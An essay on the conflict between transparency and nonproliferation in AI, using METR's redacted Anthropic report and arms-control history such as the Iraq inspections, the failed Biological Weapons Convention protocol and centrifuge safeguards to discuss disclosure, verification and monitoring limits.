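# Transparency for trust and secrecy for nonproliferation in AI

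## What is shared, what is kept secret, and why the two aims conflict

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence make claims about what their systems can do and how safely they handle them, and states may one day make similar claims to each other under a treaty. Outsiders have good reason to believe these claims only if they see some evidence, but part of that evidence would also help a rival company, a thief or a hostile government build a dangerous system. Sharing that part would serve trust but work against nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy for keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. Arms control scholars call this problem the transparency–security tradeoff, in which monitoring good enough to prove that a party complies may also reveal enough to harm that party.

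Both aims shaped a November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR had spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, a finding that Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, judged significant despite its limits. But Anthropic had the right to redact the report before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to take out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers could see METR's conclusion but had to trust METR about most of the evidence behind it.

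### Five kinds of information

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model. The program makes predictions on huge quantities of text and other data, and after each batch a procedure adjusts the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. Training is expensive because it takes a lot of compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them. Kembery (2024) wrote in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that a model with ten times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, might cost billions of dollars. Copying the finished weights avoids that cost, and learning a better training method reduces it. Kembery cites an estimate that language-model algorithms double in efficiency about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of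 5.3 to 13 months.

Weights and training methods are only part of what an outsider might ask to see.

| Information | Who would have more reason to trust | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels: what a model can do, or what its developer expects of it | Governments and public services that must prepare for it | Rivals timing their own releases; hostile states measuring the gap |
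| Evaluation results: how the model did on tests for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour | Outside scientists, regulators, insurers | Attackers, if the results include the methods that worked |
| Safety practices: security, monitoring, filters, time and staff for testing | Governments, customers, other developers | Intruders looking for a gap |
| Training details and algorithmic secrets: data, compute, code, settings, unpublished ideas | Evaluators judging a company's speed; treaty inspectors | Any developer with chips, hostile states included |
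| Model weights | Researchers who can run the model and test it themselves | Anyone with enough chips to run it |

Capability levels are mostly harmless to share. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that developers report early signs of dangerous abilities as soon as they find them, before release. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, also considers sharing the plans for a training run, and notes the commercial objection that competitors could infer release dates and cost structures from them. Belfield adds that such plans can be checked for consistency, and a company can be questioned if its figures do not match. Training time, compute, quantity of data and expected capability should fit together, because larger inputs improve models in fairly regular ways.

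Public evaluation results rarely give the exact test conditions or let a reader tell whether the company softened or held back bad news, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). More detail would help, up to the point where it becomes instructions for misuse. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends publishing the design, the evaluation methods and the broad hazards, but sharing the prompts that broke the model and the thresholds of its filters only through trusted channels. Belfield proposes a similar split for security, where a company would state publicly that its protection is good enough and give the exact measures to its home government.

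Safety practices are unusual in that it is good for rivals to learn about them, and keeping them secret can make the whole industry less safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies need to know each other's methods well enough to reproduce them, and that the documents they now publish don't give enough detail for this.

Deciding what to share is harder for training details than for model weights. A fact that shows how fast a company is progressing often also shows how it is doing so, and METR found some of Anthropic's redactions difficult even to describe without revealing their content. People learn almost nothing by reading a model's billions of weights, although researchers can learn a lot by running them, and a developer cannot take the weights back after publishing them.

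### Transparent to whom

Whether a company is transparent depends on the audience. Anthropic, for example, was fairly open with METR's staff, but in the same week it withheld from METR's readers material it had let the staff see.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be publicly transparent except where that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They also promised to share more with trusted actors such as their home governments. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* calls this general approach "differential disclosure". Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and redacted ones to everyone else.

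The five audiences that matter most are the public, evaluators, the developer's own government, allied states and adversary states, and a publication reaches all of them at once. The public has the least expertise and the most at stake. An evaluator can interpret raw evidence and sign a confidentiality agreement. An allied state wants the same warnings as the developer's own government, but it may favour its own companies, and each extra agency that holds a file is one more place to steal it from. An adversary state is the worst holder of the information, but in a treaty it is also the party that most needs proof. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), verification methods have historically had to avoid leaks that endanger security and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets.

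Rival companies can gain from each other's openness, for a reason that a small model makes exact. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, consider two companies that each either develop responsibly or cut corners to go faster. Let *p* be the probability one company assigns to the other being responsible. It does better by being responsible itself when

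*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

where *a* is its payoff if both are responsible, *b* if it alone is, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both do. With illustrative payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, the condition comes down to *p* > 2/3. Evidence of good intentions raises *p* on the other side, and trust can then feed on itself, as can distrust.

Suppose the evidence contains an algorithmic secret. The rival's *p* goes up, but so does *c*, its reward for taking the secret and racing ahead. If *c* rises from 3 to 4, the condition fails for every *p* below 1, so the rival does better by racing unless it is certain that the company will act responsibly. The content of a company's disclosures therefore matters at least as much as the amount.

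Competition law also makes it harder to limit information to particular audiences. Belfield notes that private exchanges among a select group of competitors can raise antitrust concerns, while publishing the information or reporting it to government should not. Cotra observes that researchers at AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. A company that wants to share a safety method with three others may therefore have to make it public.

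### How information spreads

Redaction only keeps information out of publications. Information also leaks through people, ordinary use of a model and theft, and each kind of secret usually leaks in a particular way.

An algorithmic secret is often short enough to remember, so someone can reveal it in conversation. METR (2026), in a February account of its confidentiality rules, lists easy ways for information to leak, such as a revealing calendar entry on a meeting-room display, a thin wall or a bet on a prediction market. Even confirming that one does *not* have access to something reveals information by exclusion. METR's staff sort information into six confidentiality levels and refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, even when both speakers know which model is meant. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found systemic opacity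 in the industry and want legal protection for whistleblowers, since an employee who speaks up may be the only source on a practice the company hides. Confidentiality rules strict enough to prevent every leak would also silence those employees.

A developer can train one model on the outputs of another, a technique called distillation, and so acquire some of the other model's abilities without an insider's help or access to its weights. Kembery gives the example of Microsoft, which trained its small Phi models partly on textbook-style material generated by the older GPT-3.5. The Phi models matched or beat models about twice their size on benchmarks.

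Weights are far too large to memorise, so the main danger apart from publication is theft. Evaluators add to the problem they help to solve, because anyone who holds a company's secrets becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and had probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive and treated both incidents as near-misses.

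### Showing a thing and proving a claim about it

Disclosure means showing the material itself, such as test transcripts, training code or model weights. Verification establishes that a claim about the material is true, and the person who doubts the claim need not see the material. For example, an auditor reads a bank's books and signs a statement, while depositors never read the books themselves.

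Even full disclosure does not guarantee verification. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a study of language models whose developers publish everything, concludes that users must still trust the developer and that this openness may reduce security. It contrasts these models with open-source software, the precedent *Blueprints of Trust* relies on, where public code brought more scrutiny and faster repairs. A programmer can read source code and work out what it does, but nobody can yet read a whole set of weights that way. Published training records are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be impossible to know that a given record is the only one that could have led to the weights, so a developer might attach a clean record to a model with a different history.

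The same work describes a way to check a developer's training record without disclosing it. Two parties agree on a data centre that both trust. The developer brings the record, and a computer there reruns a small section and checks whether the result matches the weights the developer declared. The other party learns only whether it matched. The scheme works if both sides are confident that nothing else gets out, and existing chips probably cannot give them that confidence. The proposal therefore adds cruder measures, such as a cap on the data that can leave the building and on-site staff with little outside contact. It estimates the wait at one to six years.

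Verification of this kind changes where trust is placed but does not remove the need for it. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust because many relevant details are legitimately confidential. They define four levels of assurance that make explicit how much trust remains. At the lowest level, which is the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

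Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of this is premature. A claim can be verified only if it is precise enough to be false, and Cotra finds the companies' current claims about losing control of AI too vague. In Cotra's view, the field lacks published evidence that outside scientists could use to form their own judgement and to judge the evaluators. These scientists would still have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but they would no longer have to rely on them to interpret ambiguous results correctly.

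The two positions suit different kinds of claims. Whether a developer used less than a given amount of compute has a yes-or-no answer, which a checker can report without revealing anything else. Whether a risk is low is a judgement on evidence that experts may read differently, and readers of a signed conclusion learn only the signer's reading. METR's finding at Anthropic was closer to the second kind, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are therefore a greater loss to readers than they would be for a simple measurement.

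### Three motives for secrecy

AI developers may withhold information for nonproliferation, to keep it from anyone who would build or do something dangerous with it. They may also withhold it for commercial advantage, to keep it from competitors, however careful those competitors are. When they withhold it because they fear embarrassment, lawsuits or regulators, they are keeping it from the people whose trust is at stake.

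A developer can have several reasons for keeping the same secret. A cheaper training method would be valuable to competitors and dangerous if hostile actors obtained it, so Anthropic's stated worry about accelerating other developers fits a nonproliferation motive and a commercial one equally well. Companies may likewise withhold a list of their training data both to protect commercial interests and to avoid embarrassment. They call their datasets commercially sensitive, and Belfield accepts that some have invested in collecting data or in deals with rights-holders. Belfield also reports the allegation that openness would reveal copyrighted material and supply evidence for lawsuits.

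Outsiders can rarely tell why a passage was removed, because judging that usually requires reading it, and sometimes there is no visible gap to ask about. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of 2. The private version put the central estimate just under 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have known that it left out the caveat about exceeding 2. That caveat contained no technical instructions,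 and omitting it may have denied rivals a hint about Anthropic's lead, spared the company an awkward sentence, or merely kept the text short.

Concern about embarrassing a company can also shape a report without any redaction. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships with companies affected some of its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither central nor solidly defensible.

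An outsider's best remaining clue to why a company withholds material is who is denied access. If the company shows everything to its own government and to an evaluator with no commercial interest in the material, and withholds it only from the public, then protecting its business and preventing proliferation are believable reasons. If it refuses the government and the evaluator too, it is more likely trying to avoid embarrassment. The company could still cite the risk of a leak or break-in at the evaluator, which is a reasonable fear after the attempts to break into METR's systems.

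## Iraq and biological weapons: inspections that reveal too much

Inferring a party's motives from its refusal to admit inspectors can lead to serious mistakes. During the 1990s Iraq repeatedly kept United Nations weapons inspectors out of presidential palaces and security offices, and senior US officials concluded that it was hiding weapons there. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none; Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute the obstruction to Iraqi leaders' fear that whatever the inspectors learned would help the United States overthrow them. Coe and Vaynman think the same problem explains why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

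### A floor and a ceiling for monitoring

Rival states could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm against each other. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can make cheating visible by letting inspectors in. They try to explain why states refuse inspections.

Their model has two states that disagree over something they can divide, such as territory. State A does the monitoring and state B may arm. They go through the same steps round after round:

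1. A offers B a share of what is in dispute, or else takes a costly step such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, which ends the game.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend an amount *k* on arming. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it does, A finds out at once.
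4. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ. This probability is higher when B is open than when A has only its own spies and satellites. A never gets a false alarm.

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, because a stronger B can demand a larger share, and A may respond with war or an arms race. Under a deal, B doesn't arm and A makes more generous offers in return. B has no reason to cheat in secret if

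δ·[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·*G* ≥ δλ·(*W* − *P*) − *k*

Here δ is a number below 1 that makes the next round count for less than the present one. *G* is what the two sides together save by avoiding arming and conflict, so it is the most that A can promise B for keeping the deal. *W* is what B could get once armed, and *P* is what it gets if A catches and punishes it. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward B would forfeit, multiplied by the chance that A detects its cheating. It grows with τ, so deterring B takes a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

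If A's spies and satellites already reach that level, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to open up, and A may then learn things that would help it in a war. Let *F*(τ) be what A could get by fighting a B that it had monitored at level τ. An agreement with inspections must also satisfy

1 + δ·*F*(τ) − *k* + δ·[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

where *V* is what B gets when there is no deal. The right-hand side is the value of everything in dispute, over all rounds. The left-hand side adds up the present round, what A could get by exploiting its knowledge, and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the sum is more than there is to divide, no offer can keep both states in the deal. Since *F*(τ) rises as monitoring improves, this condition puts an upper limit on monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement.

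Monitoring has to reach a lower limit, T, to detect cheating and stay within an upper limit, S, to keep the inspected state safe. A deal that relies on inspections is therefore possible only if T ≤ S.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a state would gain 60 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught, and inspectors catch cheating with probability *m*. Cheating is not worthwhile when 40*m* ≥ 60(1 − *m*), so T is 0.6. The inspecting state gets 50 from honouring the deal. If it attacked instead, it would get 20 + 40*m*, because better inspections also help it choose targets. It honours the deal if 20 + 40*m* ≤ 50, so S is 0.75, and a deal is possible when *m* is between 0.6 and 0.75. Now suppose the inspected factories are inside military bases, which raises the value of an attack to 20 + 60*m*. S falls to 0.5, below T, so no deal is possible, although neither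 state has become more hostile and both would be better off with one.

If inspections showed only whether a state was complying, there would be no upper limit on how much monitoring it could accept. Coe and Vaynman prove that in this case the two states can always make a deal, even with imperfect monitoring and however tempting it is to cheat. So in their model, fear of cheating prevents agreement only when inspections also reveal something worth exploiting.

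### What Iraq feared the inspectors would learn

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN resolutions set up long-term monitoring of Iraq and controls on its trade, to stop it from keeping or rebuilding its prohibited weapons. The United States needed very extensive monitoring to be reassured, because Iraq had already made chemical and biological weapons, had come close to making a nuclear one, and still had the people who knew how. Iraq also hid most of its biological programme for years after the war, and the programme came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 2002 US intelligence agencies were presuming that weapons programmes continued, and they were not troubled by the lack of direct evidence because they expected Iraq to hide such programmes well.

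To settle the question, inspectors needed access to the presidential palaces, which were numerous and large enough to conceal serious weapons work. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, whose job was to hide the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed was to a site of this kind. Meanwhile the United States was supporting Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's meetings were recorded, and in one of the captured recordings the participants discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

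This is good evidence about Iraq's motive, and Coe and Vaynman use it against the older theory that Saddam kept people guessing in order to deter Iran. It is less clear that the tradeoff caused the war. They argue that without it, Iraq would have accepted any inspections, the United States would have been satisfied, and there would have been no invasion. But the United States may not have been willing to be satisfied. *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), published by the Middle East research group MERIP two months before the invasion, argued that inspections had already kept Iraq's weapons capacity acceptably low. It blamed the crisis on the US policy of regime change, which no other member of the Security Council had officially adopted. Iraqi leaders came to believe that sanctions would continue however much they complied. If they were right, even inspections that posed no risk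 to Iraq might not have produced a deal, because Iraq had no reward to gain by accepting them.

UN inspectors were supposed to avoid the tradeoff. A neutral body can look at everything and tell the other side only whether the state is complying, and Coe and Vaynman list this among the ways to make deals easier. But both sides have to trust that body. The inspected state must believe that the inspectors will not pass on what else they see, and Iraq had good reason to think they would.

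### How far the argument generalises

Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did without inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so limits on aircraft would have required inspections. France insisted that any such limits include them. Britain refused because, according to its internal papers, its stocks of war material had run so low that inspections would have shown France how little a British promise of protection was worth.

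The same conflict shaped the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The INF Treaty of 1987 became possible after negotiators limited inspectors' access and found a way to check missiles leaving a factory without revealing the designs of the permitted ones.

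These cases support the claim that the tradeoff is real. British admirals in the 1930s and CIA analysts in 1951 described it in their own documents, long before anyone had modeled it. The cases are weaker evidence of how often it is decisive. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They found a severe tradeoff in those arms races at least some of the time, but nobody knows how much of the spending it caused. They also picked their cases for variety, so we cannot learn from these cases how many other negotiations failed for unrelated reasons.

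T and S are also harder to determine than the inequality suggests. Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspections in the mid-1980s partly because they decided that the generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment, so S rose without any change in the missiles. T can be just as political. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspecting.

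Experts disagree about whether past inspections worked. Coe and Vaynman treat the Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War as proof that intrusive monitoring was feasible. Keiger (2006) compares it with Iraq and finds much the same weakness in both. The inspectors had no independent intelligence, so the inspected government could defy them, and each arrangement lasted barely seven years.

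### Why silos were easier to monitor than laboratories

Some technologies make the tradeoff worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it between the two. When distinguishability is low, inspectors must look more closely, so T is high. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector checking one weapon also sees other weapons and commercial secrets, so S is low.

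Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies by these properties. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Cases | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements, with a choice of ways to monitor |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Nuclear fuel production, chemical weapons | Intrusive inspections of a narrow set of activities |
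| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft | Intelligence alone, or inspections with limits on place and time |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons | Almost no agreements |

Long-range missiles moved from the second row to the first as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and took off from a few well-known centres. US analysts could now tell them apart from a distance, and the United States stopped asking for inspections in the negotiations that led to the SALT I agreement.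 Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites for this change, but Vaynman and Volpe give most of the credit to the change in the rockets. On either account, satellites could now monitor the missiles well enough without inspections. Integration was low throughout, because long-range rockets had only two uses, carrying warheads and launching spacecraft.

Biotechnology has the opposite properties. Daley notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that its building may contain many valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Disease agents are microscopic, and the biotechnology industry supplies medicine, farming and food.

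The last row is a small sample of five cases, and the coding depends on two scholars' judgement. The only agreement in that row, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance.

### The failed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention

In 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to negotiate a protocol to strengthen it. The mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reprint, called for measures that were reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible", so the negotiators' instructions already contained the conflict between transparency and secrecy. After more than six years of negotiations, the United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 and said that no changes could save it.

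The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained the US objections in a speech printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001). He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities that could be relevant, and the list kept changing. Chemical weapons had been easier to monitor because their ingredients came from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. The US government had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful or complete information. Inspections would also expose companies' commercial secrets, since a plant's capacity reveals the size of its market and its layout reveals why it is efficient. They would expose US research on defending against biological attack as well.

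The argument about usefulness makes the one about secrecy unnecessary, because if no inspection could detect cheating, the protocol would have been pointless even if every company had welcomed inspectors. Other governments did not accept that it was pointless. According to NTI, a nonprofit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, they thought the draft was flawed but struck a reasonable balance between detecting violations and protecting secrets. The Clinton administration had also doubted that anyone could verify the ban, but had backed negotiations because more openness might still deter violators.

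Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, blames the protocol's failure on politics more than secrecy. Ward was deputy head of the US delegation until early 2001 and had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but cites the negotiating papers for most of the demands described. Russia wanted legal definitions and permitted quantities of disease agents, which Ward suspects it meant as cover for continuing weapons work. Developing countries wanted aid and technical visits, which would have taken priority over random inspections when there were too many requests. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to dismantle Western export controls. Western governments could not agree whether to copy the chemical weapons treaty, and the US government was also divided internally.

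Ward concludes that the talks would have failed anyway, but Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that in the two days before the US refusal, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states involved had supported using the chairman's draft as the basis for adopting a protocol. Some of them may still have planned to hold out for concessions, as China, Iran and Pakistan had done in May. Some members suggested going ahead without the United States, but the chairman saw no sense in a protocol that left out one of the largest biotechnology industries in the world. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process altogether. The resulting uproar led members to suspend their review conference, Brugger reported in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*. The convention still had no standing inspection system in August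 2026.

Commercial confidentiality was only one of several obstacles. Russia, for example, opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, such as the 1979 anthrax outbreak near a Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk. A government with an illegal programme objects to inspectors because they might find it, and designing inspections better would not remove that objection.

### Where AI falls

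Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same category as biotechnology. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, so inspectors would have to examine how each system works internally. States would be reluctant to allow this, because similar systems will be in use throughout their armed forces and industries. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to agree on how they use AI than on what AI they may have, but acknowledge that nobody could then respond to a violation until the damage was done.

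Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work, but they make an exception for superintelligence, a system that would vastly exceed human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think its development would be distinguishable from most civilian AI development, because building it with 2024 methods would take the very largest data centres, which other states could easily observe. They also call it unintegrated, since no part of the economy can depend on a system that nobody has built. A state could reduce what inspectors might see by housing its training computers away from those that run its military AI.

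They add that even very imperfect monitoring could be enough, because a race would be so dangerous. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race to build it. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other is holding back too. The danger of a race lowers T. It also raises S, because states that want the deal so much will accept more exposure.

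The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect a lone racer to risk an attack by its rivals, lose control of the system or concentrate power disastrously at home. A government confident of avoiding all this might value racing alone at 9, and it would then have to be at least 50% sure that the other side would hold back before holding back itself. If it valued racing alone at more than 10, it would race even if it were certain that the other side would not.

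The claim about integration is also weaker than it looks. A superintelligence that does not exist is not part of the economy, but neither is a biological weapon that nobody has made. Inspectors have to look at the equipment, and in 2026 the equipment for training advanced AI is deeply embedded in commerce. Daley writes that one computing cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed under a limit could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company organises its most valuable process.

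Moving military work elsewhere would remove some of that exposure. It would do little to protect commercial secrets, because the chips that train a model can also serve it to customers, and expensive chips reserved for training would sit idle between runs. Inspectors also could not ignore the data centres that serve customers, since those could be training models too. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more compute when they answer, without further training, so even data centres that only answer questions matter to a treaty.

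Distinguishability is likely to decline as well. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. At the pace of algorithmic improvement that Kembery cites, a developer could match a given training run after two years with about a seventh of the compute, so a fixed compute limit would become less effective over time. AI is also speeding up research at Anthropic, an effect METR tried to measure. If companies use their current models to build better ones, a project to build superintelligence may look from outside like an AI company's ordinary work.

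Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because it improves spying as well as monitoring. Daley argues that a state has to consider what an adversary's future AI could work out from inspection records that seem harmless today. The state will then release less, which leaves the other side more doubtful and inclined to ask for more.

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* works best for a blunt rule, such as a ban on data centres above a certain size, which satellites could check without anyone going inside. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the wars, when governments could have made armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian cars and lorries. A ban on large data centres would likewise stop commercial projects that nobody considers dangerous, and the more the economy relies on them, the less likely a government is to agree. A rule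 that allowed large commercial models and prohibited only superintelligence would do less economic harm, but inspectors would have to see what the computers were doing, because a data centre, like a fermenter and unlike a missile silo, can be used for either permitted or prohibited work.

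## Warheads and centrifuges: inspections that hide the design

Like a data centre, a uranium enrichment plant is ambiguous, because the same machines can produce fuel for power stations or explosive for bombs. Inspectors have to establish that it produces only fuel. Under a future disarmament treaty, they might also have to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, since a state could otherwise dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon. Examining the centrifuges or the warhead closely would answer these questions, but it could also teach the inspectors how to build them.

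In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspected state's own fears set the upper limit on monitoring, but for warheads a treaty sets one as well. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, almost all states without nuclear weapons promised never to make them, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article I forbids the nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises from helping others get nuclear weapons. Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that this ban must also cover helping the IAEA. On this reading, such a state could not show its warheads to international inspectors even if it no longer cared about keeping their design secret.

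### Two hours' notice at a centrifuge plant

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and all uranium bombs depend on. Gas centrifuges, which are rapidly spinning cylinders, each raise that share only a little, so a plant pipes many of them together into cascades. Reactor fuel usually contains up to about 5% uranium-235. Uranium at 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and the IAEA assumes that highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 could be enough for a bomb. An operator could in principle switch a centrifuge plant quickly from one product to the other.

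In the 1970s some governments held that inspectors should check only the material a state had declared. But *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) explains that correct accounts of that material would not show whether someone had also made bomb material in the same plant. To find out, inspectors needed to enter the cascade halls, where they would see technology that its owners were hiding from competitors and would-be bomb makers. An inspector interviewed for *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, recalled that the Dutch plant at Almelo refused inspectors entry.

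In November 1980 the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia, which all had centrifuge technology, set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. They wanted inspections to be as effective as possible while revealing as little sensitive information as possible. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and objectives for a planned plant in Ohio. One idea was to keep inspectors outside while the plant's staff carried sealed instruments through the halls. Inspectors would have needed remote proof of where each instrument was and whether the staff were using it properly, which Gordon and colleagues doubted was practicable. They considered such arrangements only for radiation measurements,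 not for checking how the pipes ran.

*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses released files to show that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, partners in a joint enrichment programme, also struggled to form a common position. By late 1981 the British and the Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own arrangement for the enrichment plant at Almelo.

After two and a half years the project settled on a limited number of unannounced visits to the halls, the best solution it found according to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. The operator must admit inspectors within two hours of their request. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the project considered this long enough to protect proprietary information but too short to remove all evidence of illicit activity. Staff might have time to cover an open machine, for instance,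 but not to restore a cascade they had repiped.

Inside an enrichment plant, inspectors look for changes to the cascades, such as added valves and new points for drawing off gas, according to an IAEA design guide. They also measure the gas in the pipes with a radiation detector. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* describes this as a go/no-go test, which shows only whether the enrichment is below 20%. An exact figure might have told inspectors something about how well the centrifuges worked.

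The project's members considered highly enriched uranium a greater danger than the theft of reactor fuel, so they concentrated on detecting the enriched uranium. They left out secret plants, although stolen reactor fuel could give one a head start. The approach also depends on how fast an operator could convert a plant to make highly enriched uranium. The IAEA guide acknowledges that some plants could make a bomb's worth of material sooner than inspectors had assumed, and lists weaknesses in the Hexapartite model among the reasons for adding checks.

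One of those checks is environmental sampling, in use since 1996, which can detect traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. At Capenhurst in England, inspectors' samples still pick up highly enriched uranium from an older plant that once stood next door. A more sensitive test thus reveals past work as well as present compliance. Capenhurst also has monitors that send the IAEA a single go/no-go message each day, and an inspector has to visit if anything is unusual.

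### Information barriers

Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly avoided the problem of examining warheads. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, point out that deployed warheads sit on missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easy to count. Counting these doesn't work for warheads in storage or on their way to dismantlement. Inspectors could measure the radiation from a container, but detailed readings would reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

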